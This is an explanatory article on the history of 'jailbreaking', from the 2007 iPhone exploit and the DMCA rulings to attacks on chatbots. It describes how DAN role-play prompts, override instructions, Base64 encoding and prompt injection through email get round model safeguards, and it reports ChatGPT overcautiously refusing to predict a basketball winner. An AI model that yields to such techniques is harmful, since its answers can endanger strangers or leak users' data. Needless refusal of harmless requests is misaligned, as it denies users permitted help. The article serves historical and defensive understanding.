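# Jailbreaking: how a word for unlocking iPhones came to name attacks on language model safeguards

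## What jailbreaking meant before chatbots, 2007 to 2022

Jailbreaking has two meanings in computing. The older one dates from 2007. A device jailbreak removes restrictions that a manufacturer has built into a phone, games console or similar machine, so that the owner can install unapproved software. It usually exploits a flaw in the machine's code. The newer meaning dates from late 2022, when users began trading role-play texts such as "DAN" for the chatbot ChatGPT. A model jailbreak gets an AI language model to produce what its safeguards should block, usually through the wording of the input.

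The newer meaning of jailbreaking concerns language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. The text a user gives the model is the prompt. Developers give these models safety training, which is further training that makes them decline some requests. Many also add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Most people use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and which they reach through an account. Anyone can download the numerical parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and alter it.

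None of this existed for the public when the word came into use. It began with a phone and a folder.

### The first iPhone jailbreak

When the iPhone went on sale in the United States on 29 June 2007, owners could not install programs on it. Apple's *iPhone to Support Third-Party Web 2.0 Applications* (2007), a press release from earlier that month, announced that outside developers could instead write web applications, which would extend the phone's capabilities "without compromising its reliability or security".

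The iPhone ran a reduced version of Mac OS X, which is a Unix system. Unix has an old method of confining a program to one part of the disk, called a chroot jail. All the files on a Unix machine are under one top folder, the root, written "/". The chroot command ("change root") makes another folder act as the root for a particular program or user. O'Reilly's handbook *iPhone Hacks* gives the example of a user called Joe. Once "/" means /Users/joe for him, he can't name a file outside that folder, so he can't open one.

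iPhone owners could copy music and photos to the phone from iTunes, Apple's desktop program, but Apple used a chroot jail to confine the service that received those files to the media folder. The system partition, which held the operating system, was also read-only. According to Sanglard, who pieced the episode together from archived copies of the hackers' website, a group calling itself the iPhone Dev Team got past both obstacles on about 8 July.

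The team got in through the iPhone's repair mode. When an iPhone failed, iTunes could start it from a small temporary disk image and restore the system, using private commands that could open either partition and copy files between them. The team found these commands in the iTunes code and wrote a tool that issued them. They used it to copy two settings files from the system partition to the media folder, where ordinary file transfer could reach them, and edited both on a computer. In the first file, which governed how the phone opened its partitions, they made the system partition writable. In the second, which listed the services the phone offered to a computer, they set up a file-transfer service that started from the true root of the disk. After they copied the files back and restarted the phone, a computer could read and write everything on it.

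Apple had published no tools for building iPhone software, so even with write access the team had no programs to install and had to make its own tools. On 19 July a member who used the name Nightwatch compiled and ran a "Hello World" test program, the first third-party application on the phone. Engadget (2018) dates the start of the jailbreak era to that day.

Many of those following along mainly wanted a phone that worked on any carrier. Apple sold the iPhone only for use with AT&T, and in Canada, where Sanglard lived, it did not sell it at all. Removing the carrier restriction is called unlocking. Jailbreaking alters the operating system on the main processor, as O'Reilly explains, while unlocking means reprogramming the baseband chip, a second processor that handles the cellular network. The baseband had its own memory, firmware and signature checks, and the full unlocking instructions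 did not appear until 12 September. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group) made the same distinction when it asked iPhone developers for support ahead of a February 2009 deadline. In practice the two were connected, because the team's unlocking program, anySIM, was itself an unapproved application that an owner had to get onto the phone first.

That confusion probably explains an error in recent writing. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI models, credits the first jailbreak to George Hotz and describes it as a tool that freed the iPhone from AT&T, which is a carrier unlock. Hotz did build the first carrier unlock, a hardware method, but records from 2007 credit the jailbreak to other people. On 7 July of that year, Mah (2007), in *Hackers gain shell access to iPhone*, reported that a group from an internet chat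 channel had obtained a command line on the phone. The Dev Team's wiki, in a passage that Sanglard reproduces, named Nightwatch as the author of the "jail exploit", which he developed from information he and other members had discovered. In a talk on the software tools, Hotz joked that the rest of them could only "watch in awe as nightwatch did it".

Nightwatch therefore has the best claim of any individual, though it is more accurate to call it a group effort. When the team broke into the next version of the phone's software that October, the congratulatory message in Fortune's *iPhone Apps Reinstated, iPod Touch Hacked* (2007) listed more than fifteen names, nearly all pseudonyms.

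### Where the name came from

Sanglard and The Apple Wiki's *iPhone Hacking Presentation*, a history from the modding community, both derive "jailbreaking" from the Unix chroot jail. The popular explanation is that Apple kept the phone locked up and the hackers let it out. EFF put it that way in 2009, writing of "liberating your phone from Apple's software 'jail'".

The dates suggest that the word came from Unix. The Dev Team wrote of a "jail exploit" in July 2007, meaning the escape from the media folder, which The iPhone Wiki's *Symlinks* also calls the "jailed" directory. The datable uses of "jailbreak" begin about three months later. A Way with Words' dictionary entry *jailbreak* quotes one from 8 October 2007 by Erica Sadun, a programmer and blogger who had become the team's unofficial spokesperson. She wrote that the developers had "finally managed to jailbreak 1.1.1", the latest version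 of the iPhone's software. Fortune repeated the verb in quotation marks the next day. A day after that, MacRumors' *Another iPhone 1.1.1 Jailbreak Method* (2007) used "jailbroken" without quotation marks or explanation.

Sadun also told her readers what the jailbreak meant: "Third Party apps run. Kind of." Her definition didn't mention a folder. Within three months the word had come to mean the result, being able to run third-party apps, and readers who had never heard of chroot could only picture a prison. So the technical account is probably right about the word's origin, and the popular account is probably right about why it caught on.

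The two meanings were never entirely separate, because the Unix jail was already a prison metaphor, but EFF's version shifted sympathy to the prisoner. A Unix administrator jails a program in case it does harm, so an escape is unwelcome. In EFF's version, the prisoner is a phone that somebody has paid for, and the jailer is in the wrong. Apple (2009) objected to the term in a filing with the US Copyright Office, saying that the practice "should really be referred to by the more accurate label of 'hacking'". Elsewhere in the same proceeding, Apple explained the term as software that "breaks" protection measures, without mentioning a jail.

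### Exploit, patch and Cydia

Apple responded to the hacking of summer 2007 with an update, version 1.1.1, at the end of September. It wiped out virtually every unauthorised program on the phone. Hackers got back in through a flaw in how the phone handled TIFF image files. MacRumors expected Apple to patch the flaw, and on 10 October the Dev Team published a second method that didn't rely on it. Elmer-DeWitt (2007), in *Apple Set to Disable iPhone Apps*, reported that the iPhones about to go on sale in Britain came with version 1.1.2, which fixed the flaw. Apple and the hackers continued this way for years, and O'Reilly's handbook advised readers to give the hackers time to catch up before installing Apple's updates.

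In October 2007 Apple also reversed course when its chief executive, Steve Jobs, promised outside developers a software kit. Elmer-DeWitt (2007), in *Steve Jobs Apple will open iPhone to 3rd party apps in February*, read the reversal as an admission that Apple's programmers could not do everything. The App Store opened in July 2008, but jailbreaking continued because Apple still decided which programs to admit and still ran them in a sandbox that restricted what they could do. Unapproved programs could keep working in the background, for instance, which approved ones generally could not.

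Owners of jailbroken phones got their software from Cydia, an installer and the main alternative to the App Store. Von Lohmann and Granick's *Comment of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* reports that Cydia had more than 350,000 users by October 2008. Much of its software customised the phone, and Apple later included some of the same features in its own releases. For example, an add-on for iOS 6 let people use other companies' keyboards, which Apple didn't allow until iOS 8.

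The word also spread to other devices. By November 2008, people had jailbroken the T-Mobile G1, the first phone to run Google's Android system, and Google had issued a patch to prevent it. Android users later came to prefer the term "rooting". Console owners adopted "jailbreak" for the PlayStation Portable and the PlayStation 3, and in 2011 Sony sued Hotz over the PlayStation 3 jailbreak.

### The legal dispute over phones

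Section 1201 of American copyright law, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, bars people from circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The iPhone's firmware, its built-in software, is such a work, so an owner who pirated nothing might still break the law by getting past Apple's checks. But every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office (the Register of Copyrights), exempts classes of works where the ban is hindering lawful uses. Anyone who wants an exemption carries the burden of proof and must make the case again three years later to keep it.

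EFF applied for a DMCA exemption in December 2008. Von Lohmann and Granick argued that Apple's locks protected its business model, not the copyright in its firmware. Apple took a 30 per cent commission on App Store sales and had rejected e-mail, music and browser programs that competed with its own. "The DMCA is supposed to block copyright infringement, not competition," von Lohmann said when EFF announced the request.

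To win, though, EFF had to show that jailbreaking itself infringed no copyright, and it made three arguments. Some techniques only added software to the phone, which Apple's licence might already permit. If a technique altered the firmware, the buyer of the iPhone arguably owned that copy of it, and Section 117 of the Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy adapt it. If neither argument held, EFF said the alteration was fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed uses of protected works. EFF made a simpler argument to the general public, that nobody would let a carmaker weld the hood shut.

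Apple replied that EFF was using a copyright proceeding to attack its business choices, and that those choices were working, citing the 15,000 applications in the App Store's first seven months. It argued that buyers licensed the firmware and did not own their copies, and that because the licence forbade modification, jailbreaking both breached the contract and infringed copyright. Apple also said that jailbroken phones had sent it crash reports "literally millions of times", and that it had to pay staff to work out which faults were its own. The worry about security had some basis. In November 2009, while the decision was pending, a worm spread among jailbroken iPhones whose owners had installed a remote-login service and left the default password in place.

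The decision came on 26 July 2010, and Apple won more of the argument than the headlines suggested. In the final rule, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2010), the Register of Copyrights agreed with Apple that the phone's checks were access controls under Section 1201 and that its contract did not authorise modification. She could not decide who owned the copy of the software on the phone, because Apple had kept title to the software but the contract gave the buyer the device in which the copy was fixed.

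The Register decided the question on fair use grounds. Owners were modifying their own phones for private use, and a typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes of code out of more than 8 million. Apple feared harm to its reputation and to the iPhone "ecosystem", but the Register held that this was not the kind of market harm that matters for fair use. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which she had to consult, opposed the exemption. It thought that jailbreaking might just as easily deter innovation, by denying developers the chance to recover their costs.

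The exemption covered only phones, and only when the sole purpose of jailbreaking was to run lawfully obtained applications. It protected the person who jailbroke a phone, but a separate clause of Section 1201 still prohibited offering circumvention as a service. Apple did not have to cooperate and could keep blocking jailbreaks with every update, as Engadget noted in *Library of Congress adds DMCA exception for jailbreaking or rooting your phone* (2010). In *No one ever went to jail for jailbreaking*, Elmer-DeWitt (2010) doubted that much had changed, since Apple had never tried to impose the $2,500 fine the law allowed.

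A separate exemption had covered carrier unlocking since 2006. In 2014 Congress passed an act specifically about unlocking, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Wireless Telephone Handsets* put into effect.

The jailbreaking exemption then came up for its first review. In February 2012 EFF asked the Office to renew it and to add games consoles, and iClarified's *U.S. Copyright Office Posts Comments Received For and Against Jailbreaking* (2012) reported about 700 public comments on that year's proposals. The ruling that October renewed the exemption for phones but refused to extend it to tablets, a category the Office considered ill-defined. The exemption was extended to tablets and other all-purpose mobile devices in 2015, and AI models came up in the same three-yearly review in 2024.

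## How the word moved to chatbots, 2022 to 2023

Eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for one way of tricking language models, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). Riley Goodside had posted examples of the attack the day before, on 11 September 2022, from experiments with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He told GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text was itself an order to ignore the directions and write "Haha pwned!!". GPT-3 wrote "Haha pwned!!", and did so again when Goodside's directions warned that the text might contain a trick.

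He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless programmer builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's text, such as a username. A visitor who types SQL, the database's command language, can then make the database run it and perhaps delete a table. Applications that used GPT-3 had a similar weakness, because developers built them by joining their own instructions to the user's text.

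Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and Willison hoped for something similar in language models. By April 2023 he thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing designs. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, as he explained in a later post in his series *Prompt injection* (2025).

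### The first week of ChatGPT

People were talking about jailbreaking ChatGPT within days of its release on 30 November 2022. It is not clear who first used the word for a language model, or whether anyone did so before the release. An earlier use would not be surprising, since people were already tricking GPT-3 that autumn.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used the word in the title of a round-up, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. On the first day, users got forbidden answers by asking for fiction, a poem or an actor's performance, or by claiming that a bad answer would help improve the filters. Some attempts failed, and Mowshowitz saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards. He still thought the approach was futile, arguing that if a model has a capability, somebody will find a way to use it.

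In *A new AI game* (4 December 2022), Willison described a game he had been playing. The player first asked ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, which it would refuse to give, and then tried to persuade it to give them. Asking directly first made the game harder, because the model's input included the conversation so far. One way to win was to ask for ideas for the villains in a novel.

Willison wrote that he had seen people call this "jailbreaking", and he already thought it "subtly different from prompt injection". OpenAI had used human feedback to train ChatGPT to refuse, so the player was working against that training rather than against instructions that a developer had combined with the player's text. A few days later *Testing ways to bypass ChatGPT's safety features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used "jailbreaking methods" without quotation marks, much as MacRumors had done with "jailbroken"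 in 2007.

### Do Anything Now

In December 2022 a Reddit user called walkerspider, a college student in electrical engineering, posted what became the most famous jailbreak. It told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI that didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Getahun interviewed him and other DAN makers for *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). Walkerspider had noticed people on r/ChatGPT making deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot, and he meant his own to be neutral. He said he wanted ChatGPT to drop its preset restrictions, which he thought were also blocking things they shouldn't, and that he wasn't specifically after bad content. He spent about an hour and a half writing and testing the text.

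Role play can work because it changes how the model is likely to continue the text. Safety training makes a refusal the likely response to a blunt request for something forbidden, but a long passage about a character who never refuses makes an answer in that character's voice more likely.

Users kept rewriting DAN as OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT. On 4 February 2023 a user named SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a threat of death. Under the scheme, which Vice described that month, DAN started with 35 points, called tokens, and lost four for every refusal. At zero it would cease to exist. SessionGloomy wrote that this could "scare" ChatGPT into saying almost anything. The threat could work without ChatGPT being afraid, because obedience is the likelier continuation of a story with those rules.

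Two more versions, DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN"), followed on 7 February. Some later prompts asked ChatGPT to answer every question twice, labelling the ordinary answer "classic" with a closed padlock and the other "jailbreak" with an open padlock.

The makers had various motives. SessionGloomy wanted to see whether the filters would fail, and whether the post would be more popular than other people's DANs. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, agreed that OpenAI should restrict its model but felt it had become "too restrictive". The creator of DAN 6.0 complained to Vice of "sociopolitical biases" in ChatGPT. Vice replied that he was mistaking moderation for bias, and that the moderation kept the model from repeating the racism and conspiracy theories in its training data.

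It is hard to judge how well DAN worked because most of the evidence is what users chose to post. Vice's reporters got ChatGPT to play DAN, but it still refused to say the worst word it knew or to reveal a government secret. Some of the answers users got were plainly invented, such as DAN's claim that it could access human thoughts.

### The iPhone comparison

Vice wrote that people were trying to jailbreak ChatGPT "like you would an iPhone". Two months later, Metz (2023) called the term "an homage" to the ways people got around restrictions on iPhones and similar devices to add their own apps. Metz's Bloomberg story, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, which Fortune carried, was mainly about Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student whose website, Jailbreak Chat, let visitors submit prompts and vote on how well they worked. Jenna Burrell of the research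 group Data & Society traced the habit to the phone phreaks who began hacking the telephone system in the 1950s.

OpenAI's response was friendlier than Apple's had been. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but that it would warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering paying people to report weaknesses. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he added. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

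In March 2023, six days after the release of GPT-4, Lex Fridman interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for the Lex Fridman Podcast (2023) and asked how OpenAI could keep its models from being jailbroken. Altman answered that when he was young he had worked on jailbreaking an iPhone, the first one, he thought, and that "it's very strange to be on the other side of that" (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*).

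He thought people jailbroke models because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to give users enough control, and he predicted that the need would shrink as it did. He said the same thing had happened with iPhones, which few people still jailbroke, partly because it had become harder and partly because "you can just do a lot of stuff now".

This fits walkerspider and Blunk, who wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions, but it doesn't fit every user. Altman offered control only "within some very broad bounds", and Albert told Metz about a prompt that could get GPT-4 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Users who want such answers will still need a jailbreak, no matter how many settings OpenAI adds.

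The LessWrong post *Stop calling it jailbreaking ChatGPT* objected to the word and to the idea that a true, dangerous ChatGPT was locked up behind a false, polite one. The writer argued that a language model learns from every kind of text on the internet and can produce every kind. In this view, OpenAI's training had made one careful assistant the usual result, and a jailbreak merely steered the model to a different character that was no more real. One reader replied that people meant the word as they used it of phones, where it means overcoming deliberately imposed limits, which seemed to him a perfect fit.

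Another reader objected to the phone sense of the word because it made the user sound at fault. In this reader's view, a researcher who got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to call him an enemy had done nothing improper and had found that the model was unsafe.

### Researchers adopt the word

Academic papers were using the word by the middle of 2023. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Naik and colleagues, first posted in May 2023) formally defined a jailbreak as a deliberate, malicious attempt to turn a model away from its developer's intentions through the text of the input. Its example is a translation application whose developer has told the model to translate English sentences into Spanish. A user types a request for a Hindi translation of "Hello". The application should translate the whole request into Spanish, and if it produces Hindi instead, the user has jailbroken it.

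Nothing in this example is dangerous or rude, and it involves no safety rule. The definition is very broad because Rao and colleagues treated "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as synonyms. Unlike Metz, they traced the word "jailbreak" to the privilege escalation exploit, in which a program or user gains more permissions than the system was meant to allow. The phone is the likelier source, because the press and the LessWrong readers were thinking of phones. The two accounts don't really conflict, though, since the iPhone jailbreak of 2007 was also a way to gain permissions that Apple had withheld.

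Rao and colleagues sorted jailbreaks by technique and by purpose. The techniques included odd spellings and encodings, direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, and invented situations such as DAN. The purposes were to extract information, to produce content that the developer had prohibited, or to make the system do its job badly. The researchers recorded technique and purpose separately because the same technique can serve any of these purposes. They also distinguished attacks that achieved their aim from those that disrupted the model in some other way, for example by making it stop answering when the attacker wanted to read its instructions.

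In July, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) gave two explanations for why safety training fails. A harmless request in Metz's article illustrates both. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, asked ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, and it refused.

The first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and decline some requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose Riedl had told ChatGPT to begin its reply with "My pick is". Following the instruction means writing those words, and after them the name of a team is a more plausible continuation than a refusal.

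The second is mismatched generalisation, which means that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. One example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model can learn Base64 from its original training text, but the examples in its safety training are mostly in ordinary language. The model might therefore refuse Riedl's question in English but answer it when it is encoded in Base64.

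Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on every request in a set of unsafe requests from the developers' own red-teaming tests. The researchers concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because otherwise the model will always be able to handle some inputs that the safeguards can't.

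Shen, Chen and colleagues studied the prompts that people were sharing, and named their paper *Do Anything Now* after DAN. The final version, from 2024, covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts from between December 2022 and December 2023. The researchers found 28 accounts that had each refined their prompts for more than 100 days. They tested prompts from the collection on six models, with 107,250 samples covering 13 kinds of forbidden request. Five prompts worked 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

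### What has changed since 2023

Those figures describe models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI was already using adversarial training by March 2023, according to an account that Willison (2023) quoted in *Sunday, 5th March 2023*. The company had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Metz reported that a role-play prompt that had worked on the original ChatGPT worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month.

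Safety classifiers did more to change how a jailbreak has to work. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, describes the classifiers that Anthropic introduced in 2025. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't permitted. One of them assesses the answer token by token as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. A story about a character without rules may still influence the model, but the answer then has to get past a second system.

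Neither change ended jailbreaking. In an October 2025 paper that Willison summarised, 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported success rates for attackers were near zero for most of the defences. The researchers repeatedly adjusted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. In a competition with 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes, people defeated all 12. The earlier scores had come largely from tests with fixed prompts. Collections such as Shen and colleagues' have the same limit, because a model that resists every DAN prompt from 2023 may still fail against new prompts written specifically for it.

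### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

By March 2024, so many people were using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking that Willison wrote a post distinguishing the two. He defined jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text. Under these definitions, DAN is a jailbreak and Rao and colleagues' Hindi translation is a prompt injection.

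In practice, jailbreaking and prompt injection differ mainly in who gets hurt. In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden answer. Willison thought the usual result was an embarrassing screenshot, and in 2024 he hadn't heard of a real crime that depended on a jailbreak. By June 2026, though, the US government was treating a model jailbreak as a national security matter. In the prompt injections that worried him most, the user is the victim. He imagined an assistant that can read its owner's email and send replies. A stranger emails the owner with instructions for the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them. If the assistant obeys, the owner loses confidential data without having typed anything unusual.

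A company that confuses jailbreaking with prompt injection may buy the wrong protection. A filter trained on jailbreaks would probably catch the well-known prompt in which a user asks for a napalm recipe as a grandmother's bedtime story. It might well let the stranger's email through, because a request to forward sales figures is ordinary when it comes from the owner. The email is dangerous because of where its instructions came from, and a filter trained only on jailbreaks can't detect that. Willison had also seen people who wanted models without safety filters dismiss prompt injection as part of an argument about censorship, although they too would want an assistant that didn't give away their passwords.

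He accepted that the two overlap. Developers often write some of a chatbot's safety rules into the instructions they add to the user's text, so a user who overrides those instructions is doing both things at once. Research that Willison discussed in June 2026 suggests that the two can also share a cause. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models identify the source of text partly by its style. Text that imitated a model's private reasoning could override its safety training. When the researchers reworded such text so that it no longer sounded like the model, the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Misidentifying the source of text can also make an assistant follow instructions in a stranger's email.

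Willison persuaded some people. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff writes that an online discussion with Willison, Goodside and others changed his mind about the terms. But Willison suspected in 2024 that it was too late to correct the general usage. He was probably right, since OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two reference lists that security teams use, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as Pillar Security notes in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*.

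## What the iPhone comparison implies about ownership and permission

People who jailbroke an iPhone were usually altering a phone they had bought, whereas people who typed the DAN text into ChatGPT were sending words to somebody else's computer. Calling both "jailbreaking" hides this difference and can suggest that chatbot users are as entitled to what they are denied as phone owners were.

| | Jailbroken phone | Jailbroken hosted model | Altered open-weight model |
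|---|---|---|---|
| Whose machine is it? | The buyer's | The provider's | The user's |
| What does the user get past? | Checks in the phone's code | A learned tendency to refuse, often with filters around it | A learned tendency to refuse |
| How long does it last? | Until an update or a restore | Usually one conversation | As long as the user keeps the copy |
| Who can repair it? | Apple, if the owner installs the update | The provider, for everyone at once | Only the person who holds the copy |
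| Who is most at risk? | The owner | Other people, if the answer is dangerous | Other people, if the answer is dangerous |

The iPhone comparison works best in showing who is restricted. In practice, a language model's safeguards restrict the user, who asks for something and doesn't get it, just as the iPhone's restrictions stopped owners from installing their own programs. In the DAN story, by contrast, the AI is the one confined.

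The iPhone comparison works less well for the safeguards themselves. Once the App Store opened, an iPhone checked whether Apple had approved a program, and the program either passed or failed. A model's safeguards are much less definite. In one test, OpenAI's filters missed 60 per cent of phishing-related content although nobody was trying to evade them, so a chatbot user can get a forbidden answer by accident. In another, guardrails built with a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia blocked 97 to 99 per cent of harmful requests, but also 2 to 5 per cent of helpful ones.

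A jailbreak prompt also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next conversation starts with the same tendency to refuse. iPhone owners could keep a jailbreak by putting off Apple's update, but ChatGPT users can't put off OpenAI's updates, which is why DAN's makers had to keep rewriting it. However, Apple could fix a specific flaw, such as the one in the phone's handling of TIFF images, while a provider that trains its model to resist one prompt may still face a reworded version the next day.

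The possible victims differ too. The worm of November 2009 spread among phones whose owners had chosen to jailbreak them. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the people it endangers may never have used the chatbot. EFF argued that nobody would let a carmaker weld the hood shut, which is persuasive because the driver owns the car. The argument is much weaker when OpenAI owns the machine and the danger is to strangers.

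### The Copyright Office's decision of October 2024

US officials considered the comparison in the review of Section 1201 held every three years, which had also produced the 2010 phone exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes Jonathan Weiss's petition for an exemption that would let people circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study bias. His supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, a group of academic researchers, and HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for reporting security flaws. They wanted the exemption to cover all research into "trustworthiness", including tests for sexual imagery and copyright infringement. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but they feared it would not protect someone testing a model for, say, racial discrimination.

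The opponents included the organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions, so a broad exemption might cover those devices too.

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, limited her analysis to hosted systems that researchers tested without the operator's permission, because the supporters' evidence of obstacles concerned those systems. The supporters' draft exemption, however, covered research done with the permission of the system's owner or operator, and a researcher who has the provider's permission doesn't need an exemption.

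She agreed with the supporters that the research was valuable and probably infringed no copyright. If anyone did have a plausible infringement claim, all four factors that courts weigh in deciding fair use would favour the researchers. But the supporters also had to show that Section 1201 was what hindered the research, and she found that they had not.

Section 1201 applies only to a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The statute defines this as a measure that "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before anyone can reach the work. A password system is the standard example. The supporters named three obstacles they thought might qualify: accounts, limits on how often a person could use the system, and safeguards on what it would answer.

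The Register dealt with the first two fairly quickly. Researchers banned by a provider may open new accounts, but they then log in with a valid password, which is how the system is meant to work. Most federal district courts that had considered the question had held that using valid credentials, even without authorisation, is not circumvention. The Register added in a footnote, "This is not an approval of this conduct." A usage limit requires people to wait, but not to supply any information.

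She divided the safeguards into three kinds:

- **External filters** range from simple keyword checks to safety classifiers and language models that act as moderators.
- **System prompts** are instructions that the developer adds to the user's text without the user seeing them, for example telling the model to be helpful and not harmful.
- **Alignment training** is her term for safety training.

She concluded that none of these safeguards controls access in the statute's sense, because users need nothing special to get past them. "A near infinite variety of prompts" passes the filters and produces an answer. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for malware reaches the same model, through the same filters, as somebody who asks it for a soup recipe, although the safeguards affect which answers they get.

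Even if the safeguards did control access, the Register doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them. She saw no evidence that the system processes such a prompt differently from any other, or that the prompt removes or disables anything. She therefore considered jailbreak prompts "not analogous" to the jailbreaking in her Office's earlier rulings, which involved opening up a device's operating system. The technique closest to traditional circumvention adds a string of seemingly random text to a request, but she thought even this might not bypass the training any more than clever wording does.

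The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had opposed the phone exemption in 2010, supported this one. It agreed with the Register about accounts and usage limits but offered a counterexample on jailbreaking, in which a researcher uses a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt that the developer had trained the model not to reveal. The agency considered this circumvention. The example is a good one because the researcher gets a text that somebody wrote and meant to keep hidden, whereas a user who extracts advice on malware hasn't obviously gained access to any protected work. The Register answered only that jailbreaking as the supporters had described it was unlikely to fall under Section 1201, so a case about an extracted system prompt might still turn out differently.

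The supporters also had trouble finding anyone whom Section 1201 had stopped. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study of jailbreaks, partly because repeated attempts got the team's accounts suspended. Midjourney, an image-generation company, had banned a researcher who was investigating whether its system copied existing pictures. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. Both companies had blocked researchers by controlling access to their own services, and an exemption from copyright law would not have restored the accounts.

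So the Register recommended refusing the exemption as unnecessary. She thought granting it might even do harm by implying that everyone outside the exemption was breaking a law that probably didn't apply to them. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced.

The Register raised ownership in reply to the telecommunications agency, which wanted to protect researchers who lacked the operator's permission, but it was not her reason for the refusal. Earlier exemptions were meant for works and devices that people had lawfully acquired or accessed. The proposed exemption would mainly have applied to "third-party servers that proponents have no legal right to access". To approve it, she would have had to consider the risk of abuse, the computing costs that researchers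 might impose on providers, and whether those costs would threaten free or cheap services. The 2010 decision raised no such problem, because people who jailbreak their own phones don't use Apple's computing power.

The U.S. Copyright Office issued proposals for its next review on 28 October 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, and sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. The first comments are due on 7 December. If any class covers AI research, its supporters will need evidence that Section 1201 itself deterred researchers, which was missing in 2024. The Office plans to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again, so the phone exemption looks safe until 2030.

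### What the decision left open

People who had campaigned for the exemption were fairly pleased to lose on these grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law told researchers that if a company threatened them under Section 1201 for using jailbreak prompts, they might now have a legal basis for calling the threat bogus. But it stressed that they still had no exemption. Breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remained illegal, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, still applied. Cohen wrote on behalf of HackerOne, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, that researchers would still sometimes work in a legal grey area. Providers can also enforce their contracts, and can ban users without going to court.

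The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, or going beyond the access one has. It is uncertain whether a jailbreak does either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. ChatGPT users who ask forbidden questions through their own accounts seem to be in a similar position. But the Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits, so a provider could still argue that its terms of use do so.

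Microsoft had a much easier case when it sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. It accused them of stealing customers' API keys, which programs use as passwords, and selling access to its Azure OpenAI service, which businesses use to run OpenAI's models. Their software let buyers generate images and helped them avoid the filters on image requests. Microsoft sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the DMCA, and federal trademark and racketeering laws, and under Virginia law for trespass to its property and interference with its contracts.

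The stolen keys would make this look like ordinary hacking even if every image had been harmless. But they may help less with a claim under Section 1201, given the rulings that using a valid password is not circumvention. The lawsuit therefore offers little guidance on people who jailbreak a model through their own accounts.

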